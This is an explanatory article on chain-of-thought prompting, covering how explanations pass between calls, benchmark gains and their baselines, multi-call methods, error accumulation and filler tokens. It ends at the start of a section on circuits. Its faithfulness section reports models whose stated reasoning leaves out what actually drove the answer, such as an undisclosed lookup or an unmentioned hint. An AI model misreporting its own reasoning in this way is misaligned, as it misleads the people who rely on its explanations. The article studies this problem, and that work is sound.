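# Explanations passed between prompting steps, and whether language models need them to reason

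## What is passed between prompting steps, and what counts as external guidance?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly producing a likely next piece until it reaches a stopping point. Around 2022, researchers found that the larger models of the time answered many hard questions more accurately when they wrote out some working first. The working is then part of the model's input when it produces its answer.

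An *intermediate explanation* is text about how to solve a problem, present in the model's input before the model gives its final answer. If the model itself writes the text, step by step, it is a *chain of thought*. Whether it does the same job as the human rough work it resembles is an empirical question, and so is how much outside help a model needs before it will reason at all. Both questions are easy to muddle, mostly because "needs" and "help" can each mean several things.

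### How a model's own text becomes its input

Language models process text as *tokens*, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes as basic units of text, typically words or pieces of words. For example, "apple" can be one token, while "unbelievable" can split into "un", "believ" and "able". The text a person gives the model is the *prompt*. From the prompt, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, and a decoding rule picks one. Some rules draw at random according to these probabilities, while *greedy decoding* always picks the most likely token. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains step by step. Every token the model writes therefore becomes input for the next one, just like the user's words.

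Write x for the question together with whatever else the prompt contains, and z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on for the tokens of the output. The probability of the whole output is a product with one factor per token:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · p(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) · …

*CausalFlip* (2026), a paper on testing models' causal judgment, cuts this sequence in two, with the reasoning tokens first and the answer tokens after them. Call the explanation e and the answer y. The long product then collapses to

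p(e, y | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e).

The factorization p(e, y | x) = p(e | x) p(y | x, e) also describes a procedure for answering a question x. The model samples an explanation e from p(e | x), then samples an answer y from p(y | x, e). The explanation passes from the first step to the second. *Language Model Cascades* (2022), an early treatment along these lines, describes question, thought and answer as text-valued variables in a small probabilistic program, with a language model supplying each distribution. The formula is the same whether the model generates e and y in one uninterrupted run or in two separate calls.

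A model can write many different explanations for one question, and its overall chance of reaching an answer is a sum over all of them. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes this, in the present notation, as

P(y | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) · p(y | x, e),

and distinguishes it from the probability that the same model gives y when it has to answer at once. Some invented numbers may help. Suppose a model writes a sound explanation 70% of the time, answers correctly after 95% of the sound ones, and answers correctly after 10% of the bad ones. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 70%. The same model might manage 20% when the first thing it writes has to be the answer. There is no contradiction here, since the two figures describe different inputs. But notice that the higher figure depends on two abilities. The model has to write good explanations, and it has to make use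 of them once they are there.

### One word problem, four prompts

A prompt can include *demonstrations*, which are solved examples placed before the real question. Prompting with a few demonstrations is *few-shot*, and prompting with none is *zero-shot*. Ordinary demonstrations give only a question and its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working between the two, and the models then produced their own working for the new question. Prompting with demonstrations that include explanations as well as answers is *explanation-augmented prompting*. A few months later, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the demonstrations with a single sentence.

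The following problem illustrates the difference: a juggler has 16 balls, of which half are golf balls, and half of those are blue. The task is to find the number of blue golf balls. Kojima and colleagues print the replies of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to four versions of a prompt containing this problem.

| Prompt | What the model receives | What GPT-3 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The question, then "The answer (arabic numerals) is" | 8 (wrong) |
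| Demonstration without an explanation | A problem about tennis balls with only its answer, 11, then the question | 8 (wrong) |
| Demonstration with an explanation | The tennis-ball problem with its working (5 balls, plus 2 cans of 3, makes 11), then the question | 16 / 2 = 8 golf balls, 8 / 2 = 4 blue ones, answer 4 (right) |
| First call of the two-call method | The question, then "Let's think step by step." | 8 golf balls, half of them blue, so 4 (right) |

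The wrong answer, 8, is what one gets by halving once and stopping.

The method in the last row needs a second call because no demonstration has shown the model how to present its answer. The first call takes the question and the trigger sentence and returns reasoning as free text. The second call takes the question, trigger sentence and reasoning, followed by a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the phrase, and a small program picks out the first number. Kojima and colleagues give the example of a boxer who throws 25 punches a minute for five rounds of three minutes. The first call works out 75 punches a round and 375 in total, and the second returns "375". In the few-shot version, the demonstrations all end with "The answer is", so one call produces both the reasoning and the answer. The explanation passes into the answer step in both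 versions, but only the two-call version passes it in a separate prompt.

The notation separating the explanation e from the answer y is also awkward. The juggler's explanation ends by stating that there are 4 blue golf balls, so the second call does little more than copy that number. Where e ends and y begins is partly a matter of formatting, and anyone who wants to learn whether the *steps* matter has to examine the lines before the last one.

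Researchers measure the effect of such prompts on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Four of them come up again and again:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics.
- BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 varied tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater.
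- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

In the original tests by Wei and colleagues, adding explanations to eight demonstrations raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9% for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the network). GPT-3's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. Kojima and colleagues found that the trigger sentence alone raised GPT-3's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Eight demonstrations reached only 33.8% on MultiArith without explanations, and 93.0% with them.

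The gains were also uneven. An 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, dropped from 3.2% to 1.6% on GSM8K with explanations; Wei and colleagues observed that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought. Single-step problems left little room for improvement, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on one such set. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trigger sentence lowered GPT-3's score from 68.8% to 64.6%. These results are old, and many current models write out their reasoning with no such prompt.

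### Explanations of other problems, and explanations that come too late

The worked solution in a demonstration is about someone's tennis balls and contains no information about the juggler. So e here always means an explanation of the problem at hand, and explanations inside demonstrations count as part of x. Both kinds of text are in the model's input, but they could help in different ways. A demonstration can show the model what sort of thing to write, while an explanation of the problem at hand can provide an intermediate result, such as the 8 golf balls, for the answer step to use.

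Kojima and colleagues gave GPT-3 demonstrations from CommonsenseQA, with explanations, and then asked it MultiArith questions. Accuracy was 27.0%, against 88.2% with demonstrations from arithmetic and 78.7% with the trigger sentence alone. The mismatched demonstrations hurt much less on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra questions that shares CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice format. Accuracy there was 31.9%, against 39.0% with matching demonstrations and 22.4% for a direct question. They interpret this as evidence that models take the answer format from demonstrations more than the task. They ran each few-shot condition only once, so the small differences are weak evidence, but the large drop on MultiArith is unlikely to be due to chance.

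Whether the explanation comes before or after the answer also matters. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) distinguishes *explain-then-predict*, in which the model writes e and then y, as above, from *predict-then-explain*, in which the model samples y from p(y | x) and then writes the explanation. If a model generates tokens one at a time and never revises them, an explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced that answer, though it may still be a good explanation.

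Wei and colleagues used this fact as a control to test whether the reasoning in the demonstrations helped only by making the model recall relevant knowledge. If so, it should also help when placed after the answer. It didn't on GSM8K, where a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 14.3% with the reasoning before the answer, 6.1% with the reasoning after it, and 6.5% with none.

That result does not carry over to every task. Ye and Durrett tested text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, on short synthetic puzzles about who knows whom. It scored 72.0% when the demonstrations had no explanations, 81.1% when it explained after answering, and 86.9% when it explained first. The nine-point gain from explaining after answering could have come from the explanations in the demonstrations, but not from the model's own, because it wrote those after its answer. So a comparison of prompts with and without explanations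 can mix the effect of the explanations in the examples with the effect of those the model writes.

### Three kinds of external guidance

The claim that language models cannot reason without guidance can mean at least three things, because an outsider can give a model three different kinds of guidance.

*Prompt guidance* is an instruction or demonstration that gets the model to reason in steps. The purest case is "Let's think step by step", which is the same for every problem and so cannot contain any part of a solution. The wording matters, however. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen openings on MultiArith, and this one did best, with 78.7% accuracy. "Let's think" reached 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" reached 15.5%, slightly below the 17.7% for a direct question. When told to think step by step but reach an incorrect answer, the model got 18.7% right. Demonstrations give the model more than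 an instruction does, since a worked example can show a method that the model may copy.

A *supplied explanation* is an explanation of the problem at hand that a person or another model has written. For example, someone might add "There are 8 golf balls, so now halve that" to the juggler's question. That person has then done some of the reasoning, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. The two-call method does not count as this kind of help, because the explanation given to the second call comes from an earlier call to the same model.

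*External feedback* is information from outside the model about whether an attempt is correct, such as a failed software test or a teacher's remark that 8 is wrong. It need not include any hint about how to improve. It can still help a lot, because a model that is right one time in ten becomes very useful if something can reliably pick out the correct attempt. Kojima and colleagues list an older result of this type for comparison. A version of GPT-3 with extra training on word problems scored 33% on GSM8K, and 55% with a *verifier*, a separately trained model that scores candidate solutions. The verifier chooses among finished attempts, and the model that wrote them doesn't receive the scores, so the gain is not evidence that models can use criticism to repair their reasoning.

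Real systems do not always fit these categories. Wei and colleagues also tried an external calculator, which recomputed the equations in a finished chain of thought and carried the corrected results forward into later equations. LaMDA's GSM8K score rose from 14.3% to 17.8%. The calculator corrected parts of e without judging the attempt or explaining the problem, so its output is perhaps closest to a supplied explanation, though a very limited one.

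Guidance can also come during training, before anyone writes a prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that step-by-step reasoning can come from direct instructions, or from rewards and examples. A *reasoning model* has been trained, usually by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful attempts), to write a long chain of thought without being asked. It may need no guidance in the prompt, but its training may have included a great deal of feedback about right and wrong answers. The claim that it reasons without guidance may therefore be true only of the conversation. For some reasoning models, the advice is now to leave demonstrations out of the prompt, as *Correlation or Causation* (2025) notes.

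Kojima and colleagues showed that large models could do without demonstrations if they had an instruction. This replaces one form of prompt guidance with another, so the early result leaves open whether a model gains from somebody else's explanation and whether it can find its own mistakes when nobody points them out.

### Two routes to an answer, and four claims about the explanation

When the model writes its answer, both the question and the explanation are in its input. Nothing in the formula p(y | x, e) obliges the model to use e. There are two routes:

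question x → explanation e → answer y

question x → answer y

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes by which a model can reach an answer. For example, a model might halve 16 twice in its written working and take the answer, 4, from that text. Or it might compute the 4 directly from the question by some internal process and write out the working without using it, which the paper calls a shortcut. The transcript would look the same either way, and a model can use both routes at once.

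With the routes in view, it is possible to separate four claims that writers tend to run together when they say that a model "needs" its chain of thought:

1. **Accuracy.** Models answer correctly more often with the explanation than without it.
2. **Impossibility.** The model could not get the answer right without the explanation.
3. **Causal dependence.** The answer changes when the explanation changes and everything else stays fixed.
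4. **Faithfulness.** The explanation reflects what actually produced the answer.

The accuracy claim concerns averages, and the gains reported in 2022 support it well for large models on multi-step arithmetic. They do not support the impossibility claim. GPT-3 got 17.7% of MultiArith right with no explanation, so it did not need one for those problems. Failure under one prompt does not prove inability either, because a different wording can change the result. Kojima and colleagues ran their direct questions with two different closing phrases. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-3 scored 12.7% with a phrase adapted to the question format and 54.3% with "The answer is". With the trigger sentence, the scores were 54.8% and 52.3%, respectively. Reasoning therefore appears to add 42 points when the adapted phrase is used, but the gain disappears with "The answer is", where both scores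 are close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Reading transcripts cannot establish whether a particular answer causally depends on its explanation. The question shapes both, so they would agree even if neither influenced the other. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) explains that different causal structures can produce the same observations and can be distinguished only by intervention. In the juggler example, one could change "8 golf balls" to "10 golf balls" in the working, delete the last line, and see whether the model now answers 5. If it still answers 4, it is probably getting the answer directly from the question.

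Jia and colleagues turn the picture of two routes into three requirements. In the notation used here:

- An explanation is *sufficient* if H(y | e) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the requirement is that someone who knows e can be fairly sure of y.
- It is *complete* if I(x; y | e) is close to zero. This quantity, conditional mutual information, measures how much the question still reveals about the answer once e is known. A large value is a sign of the shortcut.
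- It is *necessary* if y depends causally on e.

They use "necessary" to mean that the model's answer causally depends on the explanation, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model couldn't answer without it. If a model faithfully follows its written working on a problem it would also have solved without writing anything out, the explanation is still necessary in their sense. The requirements are also independent of one another. For example, an explanation that ends "so there are 4" is sufficient for any reader, even if the model ignored it.

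Faithfulness requires more than causal influence. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the causally important parts of the computation, even if it leaves out much of the detail. They name four conditions: the steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the account must include every critical factor, and the reasoning should meet the usual standards of correctness. They reasonably relax the last condition, because a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning accurately.

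The clearest failure of these explanations comes from work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which handled sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, which is a correct method but leaves out the lookup. The model gave this explanation after answering, so it is poor evidence about what a chain of thought does when it comes before the answer.

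An explanation can also help cause a model's answer while concealing part of the reason for it. In a common experiment, researchers put a hint in the prompt that points to some answer, and count the explanation as unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this conflates whether an explanation influences the answer with whether it describes the reasons honestly. They found that a hint the explanation never mentions can still change the answer *through* the explanation, by altering the steps the model writes down. Barez and colleagues accept that tests of this kind can overstate the problem, but they think any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous where people rely on the explanation. That seems right for a doctor or a judge who wants to know why the model gave its answer,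 though unfaithfulness matters less to someone who only wants a sum done correctly.

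## How do prompting methods carry explanations forward?

In the two-call method of Kojima and colleagues, the answer call receives the question and all of the reasoning. Other methods divide the work among more calls, and the next call might receive the whole record so far, a single line of it, or a result without its working. Text that never reaches the answer step cannot influence the answer, so leaving text out can sometimes help by excluding mistakes.

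Methods that make more calls also produce more text, and some attempt the same question several times. A higher score may come from the extra text or attempts rather than from the content of the explanations. Ruling this out requires a baseline with a similar number of calls or tokens, which only some of the experiments below include.

### Least-to-most prompting, call by call

Chain-of-thought prompts often fail on problems harder than the ones in their demonstrations. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) proposed *least-to-most prompting* for such cases. The model breaks the problem into easier subproblems in one call, then solves them in order in further calls, ending with the original problem.

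Suppose Amy needs 4 minutes to climb to the top of a water slide and 1 minute to slide down, and the slide closes in 15 minutes. How many times can she slide before it closes? In slightly simplified wording, the calls run like this:

| Call | What the model receives | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose | Demonstrations of problems split into subproblems, then the slide problem | To find how many times Amy can slide, first answer: "How long does each trip take?" |
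| Solve the subproblem | Demonstrations of solved problems, then the facts about the slide, then "How long does each trip take?" | Climbing takes 4 minutes and sliding takes 1. 4 + 1 = 5, so each trip takes 5 minutes. |
| Solve the original problem | Everything from the previous call, including its answer, then "How many times can she slide before it closes?" | The slide closes in 15 minutes and each trip takes 5. 15 / 5 = 3, so she can slide 3 times. |

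Between calls, an ordinary program appends the model's answer to the previous prompt, adds the next subproblem, and sends the result back to the model. This preserves almost all of the earlier information. The last prompt still includes the 4 minutes and the 1 minute, so the model could work out the trip time again if the recorded answer were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also used a task that shows the reuse of earlier results more clearly. The model must join the last letters of the words in a list, so "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". It first splits the list into progressively longer sublists. When it reaches "learning", it starts from the recorded answer for "think, machine", which is "ke", and adds "g". The chain-of-thought demonstration for the same list collects all three letters from scratch. With least-to-most prompting, a twelve-word list takes thirteen calls, one to split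 the list and one for each sublist.

### Hiding part of the problem from the next call

Least-to-most prompting fixes its list of subproblems before solving any of them. Dua, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions*, instead let the model choose each question after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. Two kinds of call alternate:

- The *question call* receives a passage, the complex question, and all the question-and-answer pairs so far. It writes the next simple question.
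- The *answer call* receives the passage and that simple question. It doesn't receive the complex question or the earlier pairs.

One example question is who kicked the longest field goal in the first half of a football game. The first simple question asks for all the field goals in that half, and the answer is 12, 42 and 33 yards. The next asks for the largest value among 12, 42 and 33 yards, and the one after that asks who kicked the 42-yard goal. The questions repeat these numbers because an answer call has no access to earlier answers, so the question must include anything it needs from them. When nothing is left to ask, the question call gives the final answer.

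Splitting the calls lets each one use demonstrations chosen to resemble its simple question, and a calculator can answer in place of the model when that question is arithmetic.

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) hides more from the model. The method is for logic puzzles in which the prompt contains every fact needed, usually along with some irrelevant ones. In one puzzle, the question is what color Greg is. A *selection call* receives the facts and the question, and picks out "brian is a lion" and "brian is white". An *inference call* receives only those two facts and writes a new one, that lions are white. The program adds the new fact to the list and starts another round. This time the selection call picks out the facts that Greg is a lion and that lions are white, and the inference call writes that Greg is white. After a fixed number of rounds, the latest inference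 becomes the answer.

The selection call chooses only from the listed facts. When Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selection freely, it often made up facts, so they had it compute how likely each listed fact was as the next piece of text and took the most likely one. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), a follow-up, also requires selections to come from the facts already there.

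In this design, the inference call that writes the answer does not receive the question, so at that step the model cannot ignore the explanation and work out the answer from the question. Creswell and colleagues therefore call the resulting trace causal, in contrast to an ordinary chain of thought. They seem right about the inference call, but the selection call does receive the question. If the model had already guessed an answer, it could select facts to suit the guess. The answer would still depend on the trace, but the trace would not explain why the model chose those facts.

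### Keeping one statement, dropping guidance, repeating results

*Generated-knowledge prompting* is older than these methods and has no chain of steps. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 five demonstrations and had it write up to 20 short statements for each question, each independently of the others. The demonstration for a question about how many wings penguins have says that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a bird, but deliberately leaves out the answer.

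A different model, usually a version of Google's T5, then answers the question once with no statement and once with each statement. No run contains more than one. Write x for the question, e₀ for an empty statement, and e₁ to e₂₀ for the generated ones. The method returns the answer y with the largest value of

maxₘ p(y | x, eₘ).

The method keeps the most confident prediction and discards the other runs. In one example, the question was whether golfers try to get a higher point total than others. Without added information, the answering model predicted with near certainty that they do, but when given the statement that the lowest score wins, it predicted the opposite with near certainty. The weakness of this method is that a false statement can also determine the answer if it makes the model confident enough.

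*Step Guided Reasoning* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) generates guidance for every step of a solution and discards it once the step is written. In each round, one call prompts the model to identify the knowledge it will need next. In a second call, the model receives the problem, the steps written so far and this guidance, and writes roughly one more paragraph of the solution. The process runs for up to ten rounds. The first round has an additional call because the model writes a question about the relevant knowledge before answering it.

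Their worked example concerns a man waiting for the fourth train to arrive at a station, and the correct answer is 145 minutes. In rounds two, three and four, the model's guidance went beyond the solution so far and gave a total of 135, because the model wrongly subtracted ten minutes. The program discarded the guidance after each round, so the wrong total never entered the record. In round five, both the guidance and the final step gave 145. This is only one example, but it suggests that "guidance" is a slightly misleading name, because the model was repeatedly attempting the whole problem.

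*RESPROMPT* (Jiang, Shakeri and colleagues, 2023) uses one call and discards nothing, but it rewrites the demonstrations so that each step repeats, word for word, the earlier results it uses. In one example, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third, and the model must find the total. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, Meta's LLaMA2-70B correctly calculated 180 and 126 for the second and third months but then gave 126 as the total. With ResPrompt demonstrations, it wrote out 60, 180 and 126 again, labeled by month, and added them to get 366.

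All three numbers were in the model's input either way, so the repetition added no new information. Jiang and colleagues think it helps because the model no longer has to find the relevant earlier results while also reasoning about them. Their tests fit this idea reasonably well. Repeating the exact phrase worked better than referring back to it with a symbol such as X. On AQUA-RAT, LLaMA2-70B scored 38.1% with no restated results, 35.0% with them only in the first half of the steps, 42.5% with them only in the second half, and 44.4% with them throughout. The later steps, where restating results helped, have more earlier results to look back to. AQUA-RAT has only 254 test questions, though, so some of these differences could be noise.

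### The gains, and what the baselines spent

The table gives one representative result per method, except for least-to-most prompting, which has two because they differ so much. In NumerSense, the model fills in a missing number word in statements about everyday things. DROP's questions about a passage often require counting or arithmetic, and its F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words. MATH consists of hard high-school problems. Code-davinci-002 is a GPT-3 model, GPT-J and Alibaba's Qwen2 are open models, and Gopher is a DeepMind model.

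| Method | Model and task | Baseline | With the method | Calls or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated knowledge | T5 (11 billion parameters), NumerSense | 64.1%, direct answer | 72.5% | 1 run against up to 21, plus GPT-3's writing |
| Least-to-most | Code-davinci-002, last letters of 12 words | 31.8%, chain of thought | 74.0% | 1 call against 13 |
| Least-to-most, in a single call | Code-davinci-002, GSM8K | 60.9%, chain of thought | 62.4% | 1 call each |
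| Successive prompting | GPT-J (6 billion), DROP | 27.6 F1, chain of thought | 29.9 F1, or 31.9 with a calculator | 1 call against about 2 per simple question |
| Selection-inference | Gopher (7 billion), ten logic tasks | 41.3%, chain of thought | 58.8% | 1 call against several per round |
| ResPrompt | LLaMA2-70B, GSM8K | 57.3%, chain of thought | 65.3% | 1 call each, but about 3 times the tokens |
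| Step Guided Reasoning | Qwen2-7B-Instruct, MATH | 57.8%, chain of thought | 71.4% | 1 call against up to 21 |

None of the multi-call methods here was compared with a baseline that had the same budget. This matters more when the extra calls are separate attempts at one question, because picking the best attempt can raise the score by itself. Least-to-most prompting attempts each subproblem only once, so this concern mostly does not apply to it, though it does generate more text. Zhou and colleagues tested whether longer prompts could explain its result on the last-letter task. Chain-of-thought prompting with eight demonstrations instead of two reached only 38.4% on twelve-word lists.

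Their most striking result is on SCAN, a set of invented commands that the model must translate into actions. "Look thrice after jump", for example, becomes one jump and three looks. On commands that require long action sequences, code-davinci-002 scored 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. Both methods used the same 14 demonstrations of how to translate a command, and least-to-most prompting also used eight demonstrations of how to split a command up.

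The gain on GSM8K, where the number of calls was equal, was much less impressive, averaging 1.5 points. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems with five or more steps but fell slightly on problems with two. One plausible reason for the small average gain is that a list of words or a SCAN command splits up in an obvious way, while working out how to split a word problem is most of the difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the GSM8K problems it had previously failed when someone wrote the decomposition by hand, which counts as a supplied explanation. The gains also do not transfer reliably to other models. When Cao and colleagues tried least-to-most prompting on four sets of mathematics problems, it raised the average score of Qwen2-72B-Instruct from 36.5% to 42.0% but lowered that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 27.1% to 26.1%.

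Liu and colleagues ran the best control for extra runs, replacing the generated statements with random sentences from GPT-3 sampled with the same settings. On the NumerSense development set, T5 scored 67.5% alone, 68.5% with random sentences and 78.0% with the real statements, so extra runs account for very little of the gain. Another control casts doubt on the idea that the gain came from knowledge in the statements. With GPT-3's direct answers in place of the statements, T5 scored 73.0%, a gain about half as large. On CommonsenseQA, it scored higher with the direct answers (51.8%) than with the statements (47.3%). Some of the statements' benefit may therefore have come from conveying which answer GPT-3 favored.

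The scoring makes selection-inference's results hard to interpret. The small Gopher model scored 2.9% when it answered directly and its words had to match the reference answer, but 57.3% when it chose among options. The low score reflects a failure to produce the right form of answer at least as much as a failure to reason. The chain-of-thought baseline of 41.3% also required a match, so selection-inference's advantage over it may also come partly from format.

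ResPrompt's advantage depends on the baseline. When Jiang and colleagues wrote ordinary chains of thought for the same demonstration problems, LLaMA2-70B scored 52.7%, compared with 65.3% using ResPrompt. But the model scored 64.2% with a different set of demonstrations, which had long solutions without deliberate repetition and used somewhat more tokens than ResPrompt. With the older LLaMA-65B, ResPrompt beat prompts of this type by a larger margin, 59.2% to 54.5% in the closest comparison. On SVAMP, where problems have at most two steps and there is little to repeat, ResPrompt scored 2.4 points higher than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with LLaMA-65B but 2.6 points lower with LLaMA2-70B.

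Cao and colleagues compared their method, Step Guided Reasoning, with repeated sampling. They drew 32 solutions per problem from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and had a separate scoring model choose one. Sampling reached 69.4% on MATH, slightly less than Step Guided Reasoning, and used more than twice as many tokens. Averaged over their four sets of problems, however, Step Guided Reasoning scored 36.3%, while sampling scored 37.4% with 16 solutions and 41.6% with 32. These averages are unreliable because two of the sets have 40 problems or fewer. Sampling also had the help of a 72-billion-parameter scoring model trained for mathematics, which Step Guided Reasoning did not have.

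### How errors accumulate

A method that builds each step on the last one also builds on its mistakes. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95. The chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

With twenty steps it falls to 0.36.

This calculation holds if 0.95 is the chance of getting a step right given that all the earlier steps were right, as it is when steps succeed or fail independently. If 0.95 is instead each step's overall success rate, the answer depends on how the errors are spread across problems. Errors often cluster, since a confusing problem can cause errors in several steps at once. If every step goes wrong on the same 5% of problems, all five steps are right 95% of the time. If no problem ever contains more than one error, the figure is 75%.

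The last-letter task comes close to the simple formula. The accuracy of least-to-most prompting fell from 94.0% for four words to 74.0% for twelve, a loss of about 3% of the remaining accuracy per added word. If that rate were constant, accuracy would be 88.5%, 83.4% and 78.6% for six, eight and ten words. Zhou and colleagues measured 88.4%, 83.0% and 76.4%. For chain-of-thought prompting, the loss was about 11% per added word. The errors were mostly slips in joining letters, such as writing "dte" again instead of adding a "w" to it. In this task a missing letter is likely to stay missing, because the next call starts from the recorded string.

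Chains of reasoning are much more likely to stay on track if later steps can correct earlier errors. Suppose that after an error each later step has an even chance of correcting it. The probability of being on track after five steps is then about 0.91 instead of 0.77, and it is still about 0.91 after twenty steps. This makes long chains feasible even though individual steps are no more reliable.

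There is some evidence that models can recover from errors without a separate critique-and-revise loop. In the train example, the early steps wrongly had the first train leaving 30 minutes after its own arrival instead of the man's, but a later step restated the times correctly. Creswell and colleagues describe a weaker case, in which the model's inference was irrelevant but not false. Given a question about a lion, the model inferred that swans are often gray, then found the useful inference in a later round. A false inference would have stayed on the list of facts, and the researchers suggest adding a verifier to keep such inferences out.

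A wrong step can also be harmless. Dua and colleagues examined 50 questions that successive prompting had answered correctly and found faulty decompositions in 12% of them. Usually the "simple" question just repeated the complex one, and the model answered it anyway. Of 50 questions that successive prompting got wrong, 40% failed because of a wrong answer to a simple question and 30% because of a bad choice of the next question. Most of the rest needed a type of reasoning that the demonstrations did not cover.

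Withholding information from a model can force it to use the explanation, but can also keep it from catching errors. The inference call in selection-inference receives neither the question nor the unselected facts, so it cannot bypass the explanation or detect that the wrong facts were selected. A call in least-to-most prompting receives the original problem, so it can check an earlier result against it, but it can also produce an answer without using that result.

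### Taking the notes away from an agent pipeline

Agent pipelines pass notes between steps in much the same way, but they also use tools and run code. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, July 2026) describes a pipeline built for ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles that each show a few pairs of colored grids following a hidden rule. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The pipeline used DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in reasoning mode switched off.

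Five copies of the model, the *explorers*, study the example pairs, and each writes a summary of the patterns it found. Five more copies, the *definers*, receive the example pairs and all the summaries, but not the explorers' working notes, and each writes a program to carry out the rule. The pipeline runs the programs on the example pairs, ranks them by how many they get right, and submits up to two different answers.

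The pipeline solved 57.50% of 400 puzzles, while a single call that reasoned before answering solved 30.00%. The comparison is very uneven because the pipeline cost $0.25 per puzzle, compared with $0.004 for the single call, was allowed two submissions instead of one, and received external feedback from running its programs. With one submission, it still solved 54.75%.

Errors pass down this pipeline too. If every explorer misses the rule, the definers can detect that their programs fail, but they tend to keep patching the wrong idea. In another version, Moghe and Chin let a definer launch two new explorers with a note on what had already failed. The score rose to 67.25%, at $0.62 per puzzle. This version solved 45 puzzles that the original pipeline had not, and in 31 of them the winning definer had launched new explorers.

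They also removed parts of the original pipeline to see what each contributed. Removing a definer's one chance to revise a failing program lowered the score by 0.75 points, which could be chance. Each definer also has a "think" tool for writing down thoughts, which remain only in that definer's input. Removing this tool lowered the score from 57.50% to 51.75%, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 2.5 to 9.0 points.

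Removing the tool took away the definers' notes, but it also removed a lot of text, and the cost per puzzle fell by 32%. The drop in performance could be due to losing the content of the notes, the computation that went into writing them, or a private space separate from the fields for the program. Moghe and Chin acknowledge that their test cannot tell these causes apart. The definers without the tool could also still write some reasoning in a field that accompanied each program, and they still received the explorers' summaries. A test of whether the content mattered would have to keep the tool and the amount of text the same and change only the words, for example by substituting notes about another puzzle.

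## Does the wording help, or the extra computation?

The uncertainty about Moghe and Chin's "think" tool also applies to almost every comparison between answering immediately and answering after a chain of thought. The explanation adds words to the model's input and gives the model a few hundred more tokens of processing before it answers.

An intermediate explanation could help because its words carry results that the next step needs. For example, once the input includes "8 golf balls", the model only has to halve 8. The explanation could also help mainly through its length, because a model does some computation for every token it reads or writes. One way to test this is to replace the explanation with *filler tokens*, which are contentless text such as dots or counting. If dots help as much as words, the extra computation explains the gain. The results so far are mixed, and the theory of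 what these models can compute gives a fairly good idea of why.

### What one pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the token's *state*, and updates it in a fixed number of layers, about 60 in a large model such as DeepSeek V3. In each layer, a token's update can use the previous layer's states for that token and earlier ones. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's state into probabilities for the next token. Running through all the layers once is called a *forward pass*.

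Information in a forward pass moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a calculation in which each operation needs the previous result can have only about as many stages as the network has layers. A longer input lets the network do more operations in parallel but doesn't raise this limit. Writing a token gets around the limit because the model reads the token back in at the bottom layer, so the next pass can start from a result that took a whole pass to compute. With T intermediate tokens, T passes can build on one another.

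Dots don't help in this way. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so reading it back gives the bottom layer no new information. The states above a dot can still hold useful results, but later tokens can use those results only in layers above the one that produced them, so filler lets the model do more computation in parallel without adding sequential steps.

To state the limit precisely, theorists compare transformers with *Boolean circuits*, which are networks of simple gates that combine true-or-false values. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Three classes of problem matter here:

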